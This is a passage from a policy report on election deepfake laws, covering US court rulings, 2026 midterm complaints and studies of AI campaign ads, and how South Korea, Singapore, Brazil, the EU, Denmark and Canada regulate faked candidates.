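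She lost because she waited too long. Minnesota passed the ban in May 2023, and she asked for a preliminary injunction more than sixteen months later, which undermined her claim that she urgently needed one. She pointed out that the legislature had amended the law in 2024, but the amendments changed only its timing and penalties. She had also voted for the original ban. Her lawyers asked for guidance on the constitutional question, but Colloton replied that the court does not "dispense guidance" on matters it need not decide.

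Colloton left the trial judge free to rule later on the ban's constitutionality and to grant a permanent injunction despite the delay. In March 2026 the Liberty Justice Center (2026), a law firm that opposes the ban, filed a brief urging the full Eighth Circuit to rehear the case.

X's separate lawsuit, *X Corp. v. Ellison*, ran into another problem with standing. X argued that Section 230 overrides the ban, as it had overridden AB 2655. Judge Laura Provinzino rejected that claim on 2 December 2025 (date from FindLaw). The ban punishes people who spread a deepfake intending to injure a candidate or influence an election, and X had not shown that it ever does so. She wrote that the company was "agnostic about a user's motivation", according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

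X won in California because AB 2655 imposed duties directly on platforms. In Minnesota, X could not challenge the ban under Section 230 because its hands-off approach to users' posts kept it outside the ban. Provinzino's ruling did not address the First Amendment. The court had already put X's constitutional claims on hold while Kohls's appeal was pending, according to Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025).

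Minnesota's deepfake ban could still be struck down. In August 2026 the Eighth Circuit found that the state's separate ban on false statements about voting probably failed strict scrutiny, and federal trial judges in Minnesota must follow that precedent. Like that law, the deepfake ban restricts speech because of its content and applies even if nobody relied on the falsehood. Minnesota's best answer may be that voters can look up the voting rules but often can't check whether a realistic recording of a candidate is genuine. No court has yet decided whether that difference is enough to save the ban.

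### What the blocked laws had in common

None of the three laws blocked on free-speech grounds required a fake to have harmed anyone. California's AB 2839 required only that harm be reasonably likely, Act 191 only a risk of harm, and Montana's law depends on the speaker's intent. Fraud and defamation usually require a real injury. California argued that election deepfakes cause "specific tangible harms", according to Bloomberg Government. But AB 2839 also counted damage to a candidate's "electoral prospects", which almost every effective attack ad causes.

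The California and Hawaii laws also let too many people sue. Under AB 2839, anyone who received a deceptive post could seek damages, even from someone who had only reposted it. Mendez wrote that this allowed "almost anyone to act as a censorship czar". Hawaii gave a similar right to organizations that represent voters likely to be deceived. In either state, a candidate's supporters could have used lawsuits to wear down critics, and even satirists who won would have had to pay a lawyer.

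All three judges worried that the laws favoured some viewpoints over others. AB 2839 punished fakes that hurt a candidate but allowed fakes that helped one. Hawaii's law covered both, so Park did not consider it biased on its face, but she expected it to be biased in practice because "nobody will sue" over a fake that improves their own chances. Montana requires a disclaimer if a committee intends to injure a candidate's reputation, but it requires one on a flattering fake only if the maker intends to deceive voters. Courts are especially hostile to laws that favour one side of an argument, and Mendez held that such a law is invalid in all its applications, even though some of the speech it covers is fraudulent or defamatory.

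Courts objected to mandatory labels because satire depends on the audience working out the joke. Hawaii required a video's label to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text, and also required edited clips to direct viewers to the original recording. Judge Mendez found that California's label would often have filled the whole screen. He wrote that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke," and Judge Park quoted him in the Hawaii case.

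California asked Judge Mendez to strike only the type-size rule and keep the rest. He refused because the remaining rule would have required labels on satire but not on fakes meant to deceive.

California also wanted a more lenient test for its labels, like the one courts apply to rules about disclosing who paid for a campaign ad. Mendez instead followed Ninth Circuit precedent, which applies strict scrutiny even to simple transparency rules if they compel speech outside commercial advertising. This matters well beyond California, because most election deepfake laws are disclosure laws. Arizona and Oregon, which have such laws, are in the same circuit. Colorado is outside it, and its law exempts satire but has a similar rule on type size.

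Requiring a label restricts speech less than a ban does. A short label on case B, the invented bribe confession, would interfere much less with the message than a screen-filling notice on case C, the song about parking tickets. But Watters still found that Montana's disclosure law probably violated the First Amendment.

### Would counter-speech and existing law be enough?

Mendez and Park held that the states could fight deepfakes with counter-speech, answering false statements with true ones. The idea entered First Amendment law in *Whitney v. California* (1927), where Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that the remedy for falsehood is more speech "if there be time". In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, Calvert (2026) quotes that passage in support of Park's ruling but does not discuss what should happen when there is no time for more speech.

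In the California and Hawaii cases, the states' experts described political deepfakes as "sticky", meaning that the false impression persists, and said that they spread too fast for corrections to catch up. The challengers' expert in Hawaii replied that the same is true of written misinformation, which Hawaii's law did not cover, and that crowd-sourced fact-checking reduces how far false posts spread. Their expert in California pointed to X's Community Notes, which let users attach corrections to posts, and to the chatbot Grok.

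The two sides agreed more about education. Hawaii's expert thought better media literacy could help people recognize deepfakes, but he warned that teaching it would cost more than a ban. Park replied that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency.

Her conclusion on counter-speech is less secure. She ruled without a trial, when judges are not supposed to weigh conflicting evidence, and the experts disagreed about whether corrections work. She acknowledged this but still found that counter-speech "appears to be a viable, less restrictive alternative". In her defence, both sides had told her that no important facts were in dispute, and Hawaii had to prove that the alternatives would be less effective.

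The timing problem is clearest in case A, where the cloned-voice call goes out the evening before a primary. A candidate who learns of the call at nine o'clock cannot reach several thousand voters before the polls open. The voters who sued over the New Hampshire calls had all recognized the fake, but those calls imitated the president and drew national attention. If a call imitated a state legislative candidate, most voters who heard it might never see a correction. In case B, the candidate has three weeks, enough time to deny the confession publicly, although some viewers will miss the denial or disbelieve it.

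The judges also said the states could rely on older laws, and Mendez named privacy claims, copyright and defamation. Hawaii weakened its position by conceding that much of what Act 191 restricted was already defamation, and it offered no evidence that existing law was inadequate. A better-prepared state could have shown that defamation suits rarely produce a remedy before the vote.

The argument that existing law is enough is stronger for a false voting date. Hawaii already bans knowingly publishing false information about the time, date, place or means of voting, so a prosecutor there could charge the consultant in case A without a deepfake law. The punishment would come after the vote, but so would most penalties under the newer laws.

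The main advantage of a deepfake law is therefore that a judge might order someone to stop distributing a fake before the election. Such an order is also the remedy most likely to alarm a court. Mendez objected to AB 2839 partly because it tried to stop speech before it had harmed anyone. A shortage of time on the last weekend before an election cannot justify a ban like Hawaii's, which began nine months earlier.

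### Would a narrower law survive?

Mendez listed some narrower laws that might be constitutional. California could limit punishment to false speech that actually causes coercion, intimidation or interference with voting. It could target checkable falsehoods about when, where and how to vote, or let only candidates sue, and only when unprotected false speech had harmed them. A cautious legislature might go further and write a law that covers only fraud, applies for a short period before the vote, and lets only the person depicted sue.

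Limiting the law to fraud would answer the judges' objection about harm, but a prosecutor or plaintiff would struggle to prove reliance and loss in time. A voter who stays home after the call in case A has lost a vote, but nobody can prove that until the polls close. In case B, a voter who believes the fake confession and switches candidates has relied on it, but courts may not accept that choosing a different candidate is a loss. Secret ballots would make proof even harder. Legislators could drop the reliance requirement and punish anyone who intends to defraud, as the federal caller ID law does. But the law would then lose some of the constitutional protection that comes from copying traditional fraud law, since the lack of a reliance requirement counted against Minnesota's ban on false voting information.

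A short election window supports the argument that counter-speech is not enough, because the law would apply only when candidates have little time to reply. The law would still face strict scrutiny if it covered protected speech, and Montana's 60-day window did not save SB 25. Judges might also object to restricting political speech in the weeks when voters pay most attention to it.

Letting only the depicted person sue would keep out rival campaigns and activist groups. Candidates would still sue only over fakes that hurt them, the bias that worried Park. But defamation plaintiffs are selective in the same way, and courts do not strike down defamation law for that reason. The comparison works only if the new law covers speech that the First Amendment does not protect. The restriction would also leave the deceived voters in case A without a claim, and nobody could challenge a flattering fake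 that the candidate had approved.

The narrow version would probably have a much better chance in court than the laws that judges have blocked. It would add less to existing law, because a candidate who can prove fraud or a harmful, knowing falsehood may already have a claim. Its main benefit would be speed, if the legislature also required judges to rule within days. Arizona's impersonation law already offers a quick court declaration that a recording is fake. Because that law doesn't require proof of fraud, a court might still find that it covers protected speech, but a judge may accept a declaration much more readily than an order suppressing the video.

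## Have the laws changed how campaigns behave?

The 2026 midterms were the first national elections in which AI attack ads were common and most states had a law about them. Candidates responded to the ads with a criminal complaint, a few lawsuits and several lawyers' letters. As of early December 2026, no state election deepfake law is publicly known to have led to a fine, conviction or final judgment over a midterm ad.

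### The criminal complaint against Dan Patrick

Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor of Texas, took the most serious step after her Republican opponent, the incumbent Dan Patrick, posted two ads on X with AI-generated videos of her. According to Walker, the campaign showed Goodwin at a football game in a shirt that read "taxes" instead of "Texas". The San Antonio Current noted that the ad also used the likenesses of two other Democrats, James Talarico and Gina Hinojosa, the candidate for governor.

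Leggio (2026), in *Vikki Goodwin files police complaint on Dan Patrick ads*, reports that Goodwin filed her complaint with the Travis County Sheriff's Office on 19 September, with a sworn statement that she had not said or done what the video showed. The posts came down the next day. Her communications director said the removal looked like an admission of guilt. Patrick's spokesman, Allen Blakemore, called the material "an obvious parody produced to entertain" and said the campaign had published nothing within 30 days of the election.

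If the 30-day Texas window is counted back from election day, 3 November, it opened on 4 October, two weeks after the posts disappeared. Goodwin counted back from the start of in-person early voting on 19 October, which would open the window on 19 September, the day she complained. Even by her count, the ads were online illegally for only about a day.

Her reading fits the purpose of the law, since a fake can mislead voters as soon as voting starts. But the statute refers to an election and does not mention early voting, and a court may be reluctant to interpret a criminal offence broadly. Minnesota's ban avoids this question because it begins when absentee voting opens. Texas courts would also have to decide whether a video that a campaign posts before the window and leaves online counts as published within it.

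The removal of the ads is still the best evidence from 2026 that a deepfake law may have changed what a campaign did. It isn't conclusive, because the campaign may have removed them to end the bad publicity, and many people had probably already seen them.

Advertisers can also easily avoid a 30-day window by releasing ads before it opens. Two ads in the Texas Senate race came out before the window. In June, a group called Citizens for Sanity aired an AI video of Talarico singing in a dress, with no disclosure. In September, the campaign of his opponent Ken Paxton, the state attorney general, released an ad in which an AI-generated Talarico read invented Bible passages.

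A 2025 Texas bill, HB 366, would have required labels on such ads. It passed the state House but died in the Senate, where Patrick presides as lieutenant governor. The Senate never assigned it to a committee, according to the Dallas Observer.

### Arizona, Oregon and the letters

Joseph Chaplik, a Republican former state lawmaker running for Congress in Arizona, sued the political committee Conservatives for Effective Government in July. He accused it of defamation and of breaking the state's laws on AI images, according to Fischer (2026), in *Joseph Chaplik sues for defamation over dark-money PAC's attack ads*. Much of his case was the ordinary complaint that the ads misstated his voting record.

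Gregg Leslie, who directs Arizona State University's First Amendment Clinic, told Phoenix New Times that a public figure like Chaplik would struggle to prove defamation. He also said it would be drastic for a judge to order a group "to stop speaking during election season".

Arizona had another possible test in September, when social media posts promoted a campaign called "Demócratas por Biggs". One image showed Lorena Austin, a Democratic state representative, apparently backing Andy Biggs, the Republican candidate for governor. Austin said the images were fake (Rummel and Barchenger, 2026, *Arizona Democratic lawmaker*). Yard signs reading "Democrats for Biggs" also appeared around Phoenix, but Democrats had not put them up (Swarner, 2026, *There's a problem with these 'Democrats for Biggs' signs*).

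Arizona's label law could cover a false endorsement by a candidate on the ballot, because an intent to deceive voters is enough, though the daily penalty is small. The state's impersonation law would be faster, since a judge must rule within two working days. But a declaration that the image is fake would have added little beyond a judge's authority to Austin's own denial. Arizona Capitol Times' *Arizona candidates turn to AI to generate campaign content* (2026) concluded that politicians targeted this way have "little legal recourse".

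Oregon's first test came from Jonathan Lockwood, who lost the primary for the nomination to challenge the Democratic congresswoman Janelle Bynum. One of his ads showed Bynum and Governor Tina Kotek with glowing red eyes, chasing frightened children. Another showed Bynum in a McDonald's uniform, handing a drag queen the keys to a girls' locker room. Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026) reports that the Secretary of State's office opened an investigation in July, after the primary, and that it was still going on in August. Lockwood could still be fined, but too late to affect the primary.

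Two candidates began with cease-and-desist letters, although only one was in a state with a law on AI in campaign material. In Wisconsin, which has such a law, Rebecca Cooke's letter of 30 September accused Derrick Van Orden of a "pattern" of misleading videos. The law also covers content that is not deceptive, according to *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026). In North Carolina, which has no such law, Jessica Bichler sent her letter to the Republican state senator Michael Lee in August. Neither letter is known to have led to a court order.

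Most of these complaints came from Democrats about Republicans, but fakes also appeared in Republican primaries. Walker mentions an ad in Louisiana's Republican Senate primary that showed one candidate busing undocumented immigrants to polling places. In the northern Kentucky primary, AI ads attacked both Thomas Massie and his challenger, Ed Gallrein, according to a report listed by PolitiFact.

### The parody defence

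Patrick, Lockwood and the Montana committee that later won an injunction against that state's law all responded to complaints by arguing that nobody could have believed the ads. The defence is attractive because most of these laws cover only fakes that would deceive a reasonable person, and many exempt satire outright.

The defence is strong for glowing red eyes but weaker for a realistic football crowd whose only joke is one word on a shirt, because a voter scrolling past could miss the word and remember the scene. Paxton's ads were even harder to classify because they mixed things Talarico had said with things he had not.

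Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that AI-generated campaign ads can be effective even when viewers know they are fake (Walker). If she is right, a law that covers only believable fakes leaves out much of what campaigns gain from AI. Jackson (2026) reported for NPR, in *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it*, that the rules in Michigan and other states may not change what people see.

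A tougher law would put more satirists at risk. In *Krottinger v. Deeds* (2026), a Texas activist alleges that the sheriff of Hood County, which has about 71,000 residents, drove a criminal case against him over a satirical meme about a school board election. The meme may have had nothing to do with AI, but local officials enforce many election laws and may know the people being mocked.

### A study of 12,977 candidates

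Complaints cover only the cases somebody noticed and chose to pursue. Gueorguieva and colleagues, at the University of Washington, tried to measure how much AI content campaigns produce and whether state laws make a difference. They listed 12,977 candidates in general elections from 2023 to 2025 for Congress, governor, state attorney general, state legislatures and mayor, and collected text and images from the campaign websites, X accounts and emails they could find.

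The researchers checked the text with Pangram, a commercial detector, and the images with GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model. They gave each campaign a score from 0 to 1 for how much of its content appeared to be AI-generated. The detectors flagged 7.6% of about 30,000 text samples and 6.1% of about 105,000 images.

AI-use scores rose significantly between 2024 and 2025 in races for state legislatures and the US House, and a year earlier in mayoral races. Incumbents scored about 20% lower than challengers on average.

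The image figures are uncertain. In a test on 340 images, half of them AI-made, GPT-5.4-mini agreed with an earlier study's labels 78.3% of the time. It wrongly flagged about one in ten of the images labelled as genuine, or 5.2% of the whole set. False alarms could therefore account for much of the 6.1%. They are less likely to explain the rise over time, unless campaigns also began posting more of the kind of image the model wrongly flags.

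Campaigns almost never disclosed their use of AI. The researchers searched the website text and found one disclosure, a general statement that the site contained AI-made content. They also checked 505 randomly chosen X posts with flagged images, and none had a label from the campaign or the platform. Most of these posts probably broke no law, because few states require a label on AI content that isn't deceptive.

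The researchers compared candidates who ran while a state's law was in force with candidates in the same state before the law and with candidates elsewhere in the same year. They adjusted for party, incumbency, funding and the political lean of the district. The table uses a transformed version of the score, and a negative number means less AI content where a law applied.

| Races | Estimated difference under a law | 95% confidence interval |
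|---|---|---|
| All offices | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 |
| Federal | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
| State | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 |
| Municipal (144 candidates) | +0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 |

Only the federal estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero, and only narrowly. Campaigns for Congress may have more lawyers and follow new rules more closely, but state officials have the most direct authority over state races, so a real deterrent should affect those races too. Gueorguieva and colleagues warn that the differences do not show that the laws caused them. A simpler comparison in the same paper found slightly more AI content in states with laws, about 6% more under disclosure laws and 15% more under prohibition laws.

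The study cannot show whether the laws deter impersonation. It counts all detectable AI content, including biographies polished by a chatbot and AI-generated pictures of sunsets, so its results might barely change even if the laws stopped most election deepfakes. If a campaign with 200 items in the sample dropped its only deepfake image because of a new law, its score would fall by only 0.005. Dropping a deepfake video would not change the score, because the study excludes video.

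The data also end in 2025, before the midterms and before several newer laws.

### How much campaigns spent on AI ads

The Wesleyan Media Project, a group of academics who track political advertising, counted AI ads on television and online during 2026. In May the count was 33 ads, which had cost about $20 million. *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) reports at least 164 ads, costing just under $80 million, by 4 September. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the count had reached 220 ads and $137 million by mid-October.

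After the election, Deck (2026) reported that campaigns had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. That implies campaigns spent only about $60,000 in 2024, a figure that probably reflects how few AI ads anyone identified that year as much as how few there were.

*Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) reports that spending on all American campaign ads had passed $7 billion by late October, so the 2026 AI total is less than 3% of campaign ad spending. The true share is higher, since the researchers cannot always tell that an ad used AI. Their count also includes ads that used AI to enhance footage without faking anyone.

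In September, Republican candidates and pro-Republican groups accounted for 80% of the ads, and pro-Democratic sponsors for 11%. Deck's figure for Republican-affiliated groups after the election was 90%. This helps explain why so many of the year's complaints came from Democrats. Democrats have made such ads too. In the 2025 primary for governor of New Jersey, Josh Gottheimer's television ad used AI to show him in a boxing ring with Donald Trump.

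Sixty-nine per cent of the ads in the September count had no AI disclaimer. They accounted for 78% of the spending, so average spending per ad was higher for unlabelled ads than for labelled ones. In October, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of AI campaign videos had no disclaimer. The researchers found some of the AI ads by searching for disclaimers, which would make labelled ads look more common than they are.

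Those percentages do not measure how many campaigns broke the law, because an unlabelled ad may have run in a state with no law, before the election window opened, or without deceiving anyone. In Texas, even a deceptive ad needs no label, because the state bans such videos in the last month before an election and does not restrict them at other times. In *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, Ridout and Franz (2026), who help run the Wesleyan project, blame the patchwork of state laws for the missing disclosures.

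### What a label costs the advertiser

Campaigns also have a reason to leave labels off even when a law requires them. In an experiment by Matthew Dempsey (2026), described by Gueorguieva and colleagues, voters who saw a disclosure that campaign materials used AI rated the candidate as less authentic and less trustworthy. A campaign that complied would face that reaction whenever a voter noticed the label, while one that ignored Arizona's law would risk a penalty that starts at $10 a day.

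Dempsey's result concerns voters' opinion of the candidate who used AI. Disclosure laws are mainly meant to stop people from believing things like the invented confession in case B, and the result does not show whether labels do that. A label could hurt the advertiser and still leave some viewers thinking that the opponent takes bribes.

The result suggests that labels could discourage AI ads by making them less useful, but only if campaigns expect someone to enforce the rule. Labels may also deter attack ads less than they deter a candidate's own promotional material, especially when an outside group pays for the attack ads and no candidate's reputation is at stake.

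Legal risk may affect what kind of AI content campaigns make more than how much they make. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in India and Taiwan, including Indian political consultants and influencers. The Indian creators aimed more to persuade than to deceive, and they often made their use of AI obvious, partly to reduce legal and reputational risks.

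The red eyes in Oregon and the "taxes" shirt in Texas could reflect the same caution, since an openly artificial ad is easier to defend as parody. But campaigns also use absurd ads to attract attention, and candidates ran them in states without deepfake laws too. Researchers could test for this caution by sorting AI ads into realistic and obviously fake ones, then checking whether the realistic share falls when a state's election window opens.

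## How do other countries deal with faked candidates?

Few governments outside the United States face limits on regulating election speech as strict as the First Amendment, and other countries have tried a wider range of rules. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) covers 409 laws, bills and policies on false or harmful online information, excluding those of American states. The yearly number rose from 11 in 2016 to 71 in 2025. Older measures often banned "false information" in general, while newer ones tend to target particular harms such as deepfakes. Some countries still have no legislation on election misinformation, including Argentina, where both presidential candidates used deepfakes in their 2023 campaigns.

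### South Korea bans every realistic fake for 90 days

South Korean politicians used AI likenesses in campaigns before they banned them. In the 2022 presidential election, the conservative People Power Party promoted an avatar of its candidate, Yoon Suk Yeol, that gave cheeky answers to voters' questions. In that year's local elections, some of the party's candidates used an avatar of Yoon to make videos in which he appeared to endorse them, and the National Election Commission had little power to stop this. Lawmakers first leaned towards allowing labelled AI content. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026), they moved towards a ban after committee member Jang Dong-hyeok argued that fake videos were hard to define and easy to abuse.

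Since January 2024, Article 82-8 of South Korea's Public Official Election Act has banned the use of AI-generated sound, images or video that are hard to tell from reality for election campaigning in the 90 days before a vote. The ban covers making, editing, distributing, showing and posting such material, so it applies to people who merely share it, as Open Net (2025), a Korean digital rights group, points out. The penalty is up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won (about $6,800 to $34,000). Before the 90 days begin, campaigners may use deepfakes that carry a prescribed label, and omitting the label can bring a fine of up to 10 million won.

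The commission's casebook for the June 2026 local elections, 중앙선거관리위원회's *정치관계법 사례예시집* (2026), explains how officials read the ban:

- A label does not make a deepfake legal during the 90 days.
- It makes no difference that a careful or well-informed viewer could spot the fake.
- Anyone who posted a deepfake earlier must delete it before the period starts. The Texas ban, by contrast, leaves it unclear whether a video posted before the window and left online breaks the law.
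- Text is outside the ban, and so is hand editing in ordinary Photoshop, although the AI features of newer versions may fall within it.
- A cartoon that uses a candidate's real voice may break the law if viewers could mistake the scene for a real one.

The casebook permits some uses that stop short of campaigning, such as legislators' reports on their own work, but it lists no exception for parody. Flattering fakes are illegal too. Before the 2025 presidential election, the commission warned that voters could commit an offence by posting a deepfake of a candidate they supported along with a message of support, as 김 reported for a Korean legal news site. The hero video in Rothman's example, which the candidate approved, would therefore be a crime in South Korea in the three months before an election.

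The attack ad in case B, with its small grey label, would be illegal during the same period. The robocall in case A would break an older rule as well, because South Korean law allows campaigning by phone only in a direct conversation between two people. A campaign can't play a recorded message to voters without their agreement, even in the candidate's own voice.

### How South Korea enforces the ban

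Officials mostly enforce the ban by having posts deleted. By 20 May 2026, two weeks before the local elections, the commission had asked for 8,832 posts to be removed, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. It had also made two criminal complaints, requested one investigation and issued 32 warnings. The total for the 2025 presidential election was 10,510. The commission has a 440-member team working on false information and defamation and uses detection software called Aegis, but it struggles to see what people share in private group chats.

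There have been few prosecutions. In May 2025 the commission filed its first complaint under the 90-day ban, against three people, some of them YouTubers, over fake images of presidential candidates, some in prison uniforms, according to Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering*. In December 2025 a local branch fined two people 5 million won each, according to MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025). The fines were probably for missing labels, because the next election was more than five months away.

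In December 2026, the Ulsan District Court convicted a man who had hoped to become mayor of a district in the city. He had posted a fake news report in which an AI-generated anchor announced that *Time* magazine had chosen him to lead the district. The court fined him 2 million won, 이 (2026) reported in the Segye Ilbo newspaper article *타임 표지에 예비후보 얼굴 합성했다가”…딥페이크 선거운동 첫 고발, 유죄 판결*. In South Korea, a final fine of 1 million won or more for an election offence bars the offender from standing for office for five years. He had posted the video in February, before the 90-day period, so the court relied on a rule that increases the punishment for false statements made with deepfakes. The video deceived voters about the candidate himself rather than impersonating a rival.

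A case can be reported as a deepfake scandal without involving charges under the deepfake ban. On 2 December 2026 prosecutors charged ten people in one such case, which concerned the re-election campaign of the governor of South Gyeongsang province. 정 (2026), in *박완수 도지사 캠프 관계자 등 10명 재판 넘겨져*, reported that nine face charges over payments for making promotional videos, and that three are accused of taking part in the campaign while they were public officials. The reported charges do not include breaking the ban.

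### Singapore's shorter and narrower ban

Singapore's parliament passed its own ban in October 2024, and the law took effect in January 2025, ahead of that May's general election. It applies from the day the government issues the writ for an election until the polls close, which was less than three weeks in 2025. During that time nobody may publish online election advertising that realistically shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not. An ad counts as realistic if some members of the public would reasonably believe the candidate said or did what it shows.

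Singapore's law covers anything generated or altered digitally, with or without AI, so even a clumsy edit counts if people would believe it. But it protects only people who are standing for election, according to *New Legal Measures to Uphold Integrity of Online Advertising During Elections*, a statement from the country's digital ministry (MDDI). Abbas and colleagues report that a video of Lee Kuan Yew, the country's first prime minister, who died in 2015, circulated online before the 2025 election. The law doesn't prohibit a fake endorsement from a dead leader, though one may sway many voters.

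A publisher faces a fine of up to S$1,000, a year in prison, or both. Verfassungsblog's *Every Fake You Make* (2024), by the legal scholar Lasse Schuldt, describes an unusual split in the burden of proof in the bill that became the law. Prosecutors must show that the accused knew, or should have known, that the material was election advertising. The accused must then show that they neither knew nor had reason to believe that the scene was false. Someone who reposts a convincing fake in good faith could therefore escape punishment, but would have to prove good faith. The law exempts private messages and authorised news organisations. It has no separate exemption for satire, although an absurd scene like the one in case C should fail the law's realism test.

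The main advantage of Singapore's law is speed. The returning officer, who runs the election, can order the publisher, a social network or an internet provider to remove or block a fake without first going to court. A social media company that refuses can be fined up to S$1 million. Candidates can ask for a review, and lying in such a request is an offence, which should discourage politicians from calling genuine recordings fake.

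No prosecution under this law is publicly known. During the 2025 campaign the authorities ordered Meta to block posts by foreigners, but under separate rules about foreign election advertising. Schuldt noted that Singapore's broader 2019 law on online falsehoods had led to no criminal convictions in its first five years.

### Brazil's election court can unseat a candidate

In Brazil, the Superior Electoral Court issues detailed regulations before each election and judges disputes over them. In February 2024 it banned the use of AI-made or AI-altered audio and video that creates or changes a person's voice or image to help or harm a candidate, even if the person agreed. Campaigns may use AI for other purposes if they disclose it, and they need no label for minor work such as improving picture quality.

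A candidate who breaks the ban can lose the right to run or, if elected, lose the office. The threat is credible because in 2021 the court removed Fernando Francischini, a state legislator, for claiming in a live Facebook video on election day in 2018 that voting machines were rigged, though that case didn't involve AI. Platforms can also become liable if they leave certain illegal content online during the campaign.

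Brazil's regional electoral courts ordered the removal of deepfakes during the 2024 municipal elections. In March 2026 the Superior Electoral Court went further and banned anyone from publishing new AI-made material that uses a candidate's image or voice, even with a label, from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. The ban targets the period when a candidate has least time to reply. It is much shorter than South Korea's, so it is easier to defend as a response to that problem.

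Brazil's October 2026 general elections were the first national test of that rule. It is too early to judge the heaviest penalties, because cases that could unseat a winner often run for months. The case that barred former president Jair Bolsonaro from office over his conduct in 2022 was not decided until June 2023.

The ban has no express exception for parody, but Brazilian satirists have some constitutional protection. In 2018 the country's Supreme Court struck down a law that stopped broadcasters from mocking candidates in the months before an election. A comedian would still have to persuade a judge that a realistic fake is humour and not propaganda.

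In Brazil and South Korea, a candidate's consent does not make a fake acceptable. Indonesia's Constitutional Court has applied similar reasoning to candidates' own photographs. In January 2025 it held that excessive AI retouching is incompatible with honest elections because it can stop voters from making an informed choice, according to MKRI's *AI-Enhanced 'Personal Image' Pictures Violate Principles of 'Confidential' and 'Honest'* (2025). To apply this rule, officials would need some way to decide when ordinary retouching becomes excessive.

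### Labelling duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act does not ban faked candidates. Article 50 requires people to disclose them, and it divides the work between two parties.

The provider must mark its system's output in a machine-readable form so that software can detect it as artificial, and the marking must be as robust as is technically feasible. The deployer, meaning a professional user under the Act, must tell the audience that a deepfake is artificial. In case B, the party that commissions the attack ad is therefore responsible for the visible label, and the company that sold it the video tool is responsible for the hidden mark. Either can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

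The Act has two exceptions that matter for satire. It excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so the citizen who made the parking ticket song in case C does not have to label it. Professional satirists must disclose the fake, but can do so in a way that does not spoil the work. This is more flexible than California's screen-filling notice.

Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, the amendment that took effect in July, kept that date for deployers but gave providers of systems on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Article 50 has therefore applied in full only since the beginning of this month, and no fine over a faked candidate is publicly known.

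A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. Paid political ads must carry a label that identifies them as political, names the sponsor and gives access to details such as the amount spent. Fines can reach 6% of a company's turnover. The regulation doesn't require ads to be true, so an ad with an invented confession can comply as long as it names the sponsor. The regulation's largest effect so far may be that Meta and Google stopped carrying political ads in the EU instead of complying, which leaves campaigns with unpaid posts, television and smaller sites.

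This approach does little against people who set out to deceive, because they will not label their fakes. A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, for example, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, though she went on to win. A hidden mark in a cloned-voice call like the one in case A might help investigators afterwards, if it survived the phone network, but voters listening to the call would not hear it. European countries still depend on their national criminal laws to deal with deceptions like these.

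### Denmark's proposed right over one's own face and voice

In 2025, Denmark's government announced a plan to amend the Copyright Act to give everyone a legal right over realistic digital imitations of their appearance and voice. Abbas and colleagues, who cover developments through August 2026, still describe the amendment as a proposal. They say it would be the first law against deepfakes to treat a person's features as intellectual property that the person controls.

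The right would belong to ordinary people as well as performers. A depicted person could demand that a platform remove the imitation and claim compensation from whoever shared it. As with the American right of publicity, the claim depends on a lack of consent, so the label in case B would not be a defence.

The draft exempts caricature, satire, parody and criticism of people in power, unless the imitation amounts to misinformation and could seriously endanger other people's rights or interests. A Danish campaign would presumably call case B satire, as campaigns did in Texas and Oregon, and a court would have to decide whether the fake was mainly satire or mainly misinformation. The right protects only the person depicted, so it would not stop a flattering fake that the candidate approved. There has been no enforcement.

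### Impersonation and defamation in Canada and Taiwan

Canada has an offence similar to the federal American provision on posing as another campaign, but it applies even if the offender is not a rival candidate or raising money. Section 480.1 of the Canada Elections Act makes it a crime for anyone to falsely present themselves as a candidate, or as someone acting for a candidate or party, intending to mislead the public. A neighbouring section covers material falsely presented as coming from a candidate or party, with an exception for parody and satire. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of C$50,000.

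The offence grew out of a real case that resembles case A. On election day in 2011, thousands of voters, mostly in Guelph, Ontario, received automated calls that claimed to come from the national election agency and sent them to the wrong polling place. In 2014 a court convicted Michael Sona, a Conservative campaign worker, of trying to stop people voting and sentenced him to nine months in jail. Parliament added the impersonation offence that year. Steve Kramer, by contrast, was acquitted, but Sona's calls concerned a general election, which nobody could argue was only a straw poll.

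The law is less clear about deepfakes posted under the maker's own name. Van Orden's clip of Rebecca Cooke would raise the question of whether he had pretended to be her or had only made her appear to say things she hadn't said. The Canadian government's Bill C-25, introduced in March 2026, proposed extending the impersonation rules to realistic deepfakes. There is no widely known conviction for faking a candidate with AI.

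Canada also bans people from trying to affect an election by claiming during the campaign that a candidate has committed a crime, if they know the claim is false. This ban would fit case B well. In 2021 an Ontario judge struck down an earlier version because it could punish people who made an honest mistake, and Parliament then restored the requirement that the person know the claim is false.

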